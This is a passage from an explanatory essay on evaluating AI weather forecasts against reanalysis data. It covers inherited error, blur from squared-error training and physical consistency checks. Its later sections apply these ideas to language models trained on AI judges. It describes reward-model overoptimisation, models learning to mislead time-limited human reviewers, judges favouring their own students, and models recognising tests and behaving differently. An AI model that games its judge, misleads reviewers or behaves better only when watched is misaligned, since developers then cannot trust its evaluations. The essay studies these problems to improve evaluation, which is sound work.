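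Both signs can mislead. A five-day forecast will nearly always be worse than ERA5, because ERA5 has used observations from the day itself, so a larger error is most informative about emulation at short range. A model can also beat ERA5 without any new source of information. Suppose ERA5 has a constant bias of 0.5 K at a station and a random error of 1.0 K, which combine to an RMSE of 1.12 K. A model can learn the bias but can't predict the random error, so it doesn't reproduce it. If the model adds its own random error of 0.7 K, its RMSE is only 0.86 K. GraphCast did something like this in Ethiopia, where it left out ERA5's false warm mornings and apparently learned only a small bias from them. A model can also get extra information from fine-tuning on other data, as with WeatherNext 2, whose ranking depended on which analysis served as the reference.

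To measure how much of a forecast's skill also exists in the reanalysis, Wahl uses a method from Glowienka-Hense, Hense and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing forecast systems with multiple correlation decomposition based on partial correlation*. It needs three correlations: F between the forecast and the observations, A between the reanalysis and the observations, and C between the forecast and the reanalysis. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one series explains in another. Together, the forecast and the reanalysis explain this share of the variation in the observations:

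total = (F² + A² − 2 × F × A × C) / (1 − C²)

The forecast's unique contribution is the total minus A², and the reanalysis's is the total minus F². Whatever remains of the total is information that both contain. With F = 0.80, A = 0.90 and C = 0.85, the result is:

| Variation in the station readings | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained by both | 63.6% |
| Explained only by the reanalysis | 17.4% |
| Explained only by the forecast | 0.4% |
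| Explained by neither | 18.6% |

The forecast explains 64% of the variation, and nearly all of that is also in the reanalysis. The model failed to reproduce the 17.4%, either because it learned poorly or because that part was unpredictable.

Glowienka-Hense and colleagues add a quantity that comes closer to inherited error. It is the share of the forecast's own variation that also appears in the reanalysis but not in the observations:

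(C − F × A)² / (1 − A²)

Here it is 8.9%, some of which may be real weather that the station misses because of representativeness error. Like the earlier correlations with soundings, the method can't detect a constant bias. Wahl's comparison of errors would detect it, so the two parts of the approach should be used together.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that learned from a judge's labels. Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 transcripts, each of which is either honest or deceptive, and two models have trained on that judge's labels for other transcripts:

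| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors that the model repeats | 80 | 40 |
| New errors | 40 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 88% | 96% |
| Agreement with the judge | 94% | 94% |

The judge can't tell P and Q apart, although P makes three times as many errors. A model like Q can be more accurate than the judge that trained it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often outperform the weaker model. In that case, the answer to Wahl's question is probably that the extra information came from the strong model's earlier training. A test that uses the weak labels as the truth marks the strong model wrong wherever it corrects one of them.

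### When training and testing use the same score

A model trained on the reference can copy its errors, and the formula that measures the model's distance to the reference creates a second problem. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) begin their list of open questions by asking whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same scoring rule, and whether using a different rule for evaluation would unfairly disadvantage the model.

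Squared error shows why this matters. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation. Measure some weather variable as a departure from its average, in units that make its standard deviation 1. If the forecast has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the truth, then

mean squared error = s² + 1 − 2 × s × r

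A realistic forecast varies as much as the weather does, so s = 1. But the error is smallest when s equals the correlation, r. If r = 0.6, the realistic forecast has a mean squared error of 0.80. Shrinking every predicted departure to 60% of its size reduces the error by 20%, to 0.64, without adding any information about the weather.

On a map, the shrinking shows up as blur, which reduces the double penalty described earlier for misplaced rain. Small features suffer most from that penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) represents a weather feature as a wave and calculates the cost of misplacing it. For a wave with amplitude A, the mean squared error is

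A² × (1 − cos φ)

where φ is the displacement as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. The paper says that a 50 km displacement costs 1,600 times more for a wave about 200 km long than for one about 8,000 km long. (That figure relies on an approximation for small displacements, and the formula itself gives about 1,300.) Leaving the wave out altogether costs A²/2. By the same formula, a forecast with no wave therefore beats a forecast with a perfectly shaped wave as soon as the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, or about 33 km for the short wave.

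Unlike ordinary overfitting, this circularity doesn't show up in tests on later years, because the blurred forecast has a lower squared error even on data the model has never seen.

Subich and colleagues also tested whether the training score causes the blur. They rewrote the squared error to penalize the wrong amount of variation separately from a poor match with the real pattern, so that a model can no longer improve its score by predicting too little variation. They continued GraphCast's training with the new formula for about 26 GPU-days. Its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which it produces features of realistic strength, went from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its predictions of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. Since the data and the model's design stayed the same, the old score probably caused most of the blur.

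So the answer to Bröcker and colleagues' question is partly yes. A low squared error is an achievement, but some of an AI model's lead over a physical model may come from shrinking uncertain features, which physical models don't do. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, propose splitting the error into missing information and noise. Smoothing a forecast reduces the noise without changing the information, but a plain RMSE doesn't separate the two.

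### Physical checks that expose smoothing

A tester can also ignore the training score and check whether a forecast obeys the physics of the atmosphere. Outside the tropics, most of the large-scale wind is geostrophic, meaning that it follows from the pressure pattern and the Earth's rotation. The rest is small but important because it makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain.

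Bonavita checked this balance in Pangu-Weather, which trained on absolute rather than squared error but also produces smooth forecasts. The rest of the wind was too weak relative to the geostrophic part, and it weakened further as the forecast went on. Over the sea, the upward and downward motion implied by Pangu-Weather's winds was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from ERA5's own physical model, and about half as strong as in ECMWF's operational forecasts. Pangu-Weather and ERA5's model have the same nominal resolution, so a coarse grid doesn't explain the difference between them. But the averages cover only a few days in September 2023 and one early AI model, so the exact percentages may not apply to later models.

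The weakness was obvious in individual storms. Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri five and a half days ahead. ECMWF's physical model forecast 957, and the actual pressure was 944 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). On ordinary maps of pressure and wind, the two models' forecasts looked much alike.

Bröcker and colleagues explain why such checks mean something different for physical models and AI models. A physical model has its balances built in, so a failed check means there is a mistake in the design or the code. An AI model has at best learned them from data. Passing in ten storms is encouraging, but the model's structure doesn't guarantee that it will pass in another.

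In *What is a realistic forecast?*, Ben-Bouallègue (2026) calls these checks falsification, since a forecast that breaks the laws of physics must be wrong whatever its score. But a forecast can obey every law and still put a storm in the wrong place. Making a forecast more realistic can even increase its squared error. The formula from Subich and colleagues implies that restoring the full variation in the example would raise the error from 0.64 back to 0.80.

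Checking only the total amount of variation isn't enough either, because errors at different scales could partly cancel. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) found that a model smoothed large scales while adding noise at fine ones.

### Judging a forecast by what it was asked to predict

A good reply to these criticisms is that a model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is smooth. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the average forecast is half a storm in each. That weather will never occur, but forecasting it minimizes the expected squared error. *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026) finds that an ideally trained model would approximately follow this average over the forecast ranges used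 in training. Bonavita's results suggest that Pangu-Weather fell short of this ideal, since even 12 to 24 hours ahead it had lost much more fine detail than the average of ECMWF's ensemble.

The statistical basis for the reply is in Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters on 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the price is generated and forecasts its average for the day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Lower scores are better:

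| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Two people who knew nothing about the price each beat the statistician on one of the scores. The statistician forecast the average, which is the best answer only under squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which was less than half the average here. A statistician who forecast the median would have scored 0.86 and won. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity and use a score that suits it. On this view, training and testing with the same rule is good practice.

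*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters for record-breaking weather. It compares three AI models with HRES on the same cases from 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it predicted were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, but only 29% of the records it predicted were false alarms.

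If the score counts only cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally wins, because the score ignores its false alarms. A forecaster could do well on that score by predicting extremes every day. Another score, a squared error weighted towards values beyond the old record, penalises false alarms heavily and favours the AI models at longer ranges. If the old record is 40 °C, a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C gets a penalty of 3, while a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C gets a penalty of only 1. That would be an odd choice for a heat warning service, for which missing a record is usually worse than raising a false alarm. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the disagreement between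 the scores came from how readily each model predicts a record.

Wessel and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by comparing ensembles instead of single forecasts. Some circularity remains, because WeatherNext 2 was trained on the CRPS, the score for ensembles described earlier, and then scored 25% better on it than ECMWF's ensemble for temperatures 72 hours ahead. But WeatherGen, which was trained differently, also beat ECMWF's ensemble on the CRPS, by 17%. And WeatherNext 2 did well on a check of its probabilities that it wasn't trained on. Heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times for ECMWF's ensemble. Training on the evaluation score therefore can't explain the whole lead, though all these figures use the operational analysis as the reference.

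The reply is weaker for language models. Some people want to know the average of the possible temperatures, but hardly anyone wants an AI judge's approval for its own sake. Developers want honest answers, and they train on the judge's approval because they can measure it. If a model wins approval with a convincing false statement, the training rewards it even though the developers wanted an honest answer.

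### What training on a judge does to its scores

Even choosing between finished models is a mild form of training. Suppose a laboratory has 50 versions of a model, and their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's error also varies by 1 point from version to version, independently of quality. This is a consistent error, such as a taste for long answers, so running the judge again won't remove it. If the laboratory keeps the version with the highest score, its lead over the average version depends on who measures it:

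| Grader | Average lead of the chosen version |
|---|---|
| The judge that chose it | 3.2 points |
| Another judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's | 2.5 points |
| Another judge, with independent errors | 1.6 points |
| Error-free labels | 1.6 points |

Half of the lead measured with the first judge comes from that judge's own error. The related judge also shows most of this false gain, while the independent judge gives the correct lead on average.

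In this example, selection never makes the model worse, but training can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model scores answers during training, usually after learning from people's preferences. The researchers needed a known truth, like the one a simulated atmosphere provides, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

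The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of a standard measure of how much their outputs differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the optimisation consists of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, then

true score = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula is

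true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and ones trained on more data allowed more improvement before the decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, keeping the best of 6 answers gives a true score of about 0.75, and keeping the best of 150 gives 1.0. Keeping the best of 22,000 lowers the true score to 0.75, although the smaller reward model gives those answers the highest scores.

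The language models in that experiment were tiny by 2026 standards, so the turning points won't carry over to current models. But later work found the same problem in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) saw a similar decline with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried combining several reward models. This helped, especially when the models had been pretrained separately, but didn't solve the problem because all the models made some of the same mistakes.

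A model can also learn to satisfy a reference made up of people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and then asked people with limited time to check the answers. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. A reviewer's error rate measured before training can therefore be too low for the trained model. An AI judge's sensitivity and specificity may also change, so testers need to measure them again after training.

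### Judges that grade their own students

A judge can also influence a model by writing its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three models as judges. In most pairings, a judge favoured the student trained on its own answers. The judges scored the same students, so a student that was better overall should have done well with all of them. The effect was much stronger when students had learned to copy a judge's answers than when they had learned from preferences between answers.

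The judges were poor at recognising their own student models' answers, so hiding which model wrote an answer probably wouldn't remove the bias. Style and shared habits may be enough to cause it. Preference leakage is therefore harder to avoid than the label effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

In practice, these results mean that a judge used to train or select a model can't be the only one that grades it. Training here includes writing or filtering the training data, and selection includes choosing which version to release. Grading with a related judge only partly solves the problem, as the 2.5 points in the table show. The best check is a set of trusted labels on the final model's own transcripts.

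The training judge can still be useful next to an outside grader. Suppose a model's scores change like this during training:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 70 | 85 | 92 |
| Outside grader | 70 | 78 | 74 |

The last version scores highest with the training judge, but the widening gap suggests that the model has started to exploit the judge's errors, so the laboratory would do better to keep the middle version. If it uses the outside grader to make that choice, however, the 78 becomes slightly too high on average, because the same grader was used to select the model. The laboratory then needs another grader or fresh labels for the final score.

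The rule has a drawback, since the judge used in training may be the most accurate one available. A laboratory that wants to keep using that judge could correct its scores with trusted labels, as long as the labels are for the final model's outputs. The laboratory can't assume that the judge is as accurate on a model trained to score well with it as on other models.

Executed checks serve the same purpose as physical balances in weather forecasting. They can test whether a model's report on its work agrees with the log and whether the papers it cites exist. The judge's opinion doesn't affect the result, so a model that has learned to satisfy the judge can still fail. However, if developers add such a check to the training, the model may learn to pass it without improving otherwise.

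### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that a conversation is a test and behave differently because of it. This problem has no counterpart in weather forecasting, where GraphCast produces the same forecast from the same data whether or not anyone plans to score it.

Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognition is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without it.

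The 43% figure from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is more worrying because it counts transcripts on which recognition seemed to shape a real choice. It doesn't show how the choices changed. A model might be more careful in a test, or less careful because it believes nobody can be harmed.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can make a model look better. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some cases when Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with this recognition. Suppressing these signals may have side effects, so this isn't a clean measurement of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

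As a rough illustration, suppose an audit finds violations in 1% of conversations, and recognition affects 43% of all conversations. If the model never breaks a rule in the affected conversations, all the violations come from the other 57%, where the rate is about 1.75%. That would be the better estimate for real use if the two groups are otherwise alike. They may not be, since the scenarios that look most artificial may also contain the strongest temptations.

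None of the earlier remedies corrects this. Even if the judge read every transcript correctly, the trusted labels were perfect and the test items were new to everyone, the audit would still measure only how the model behaves in audits. Evidence about how it behaves elsewhere has to come from real use, such as incident reports or a sample of conversations that users have agreed to share. If violations are more common in real use than in the audit, the model may be recognizing the audit, or the mix of tasks may be different. Comparing similar tasks in both settings would help to separate these explanations.
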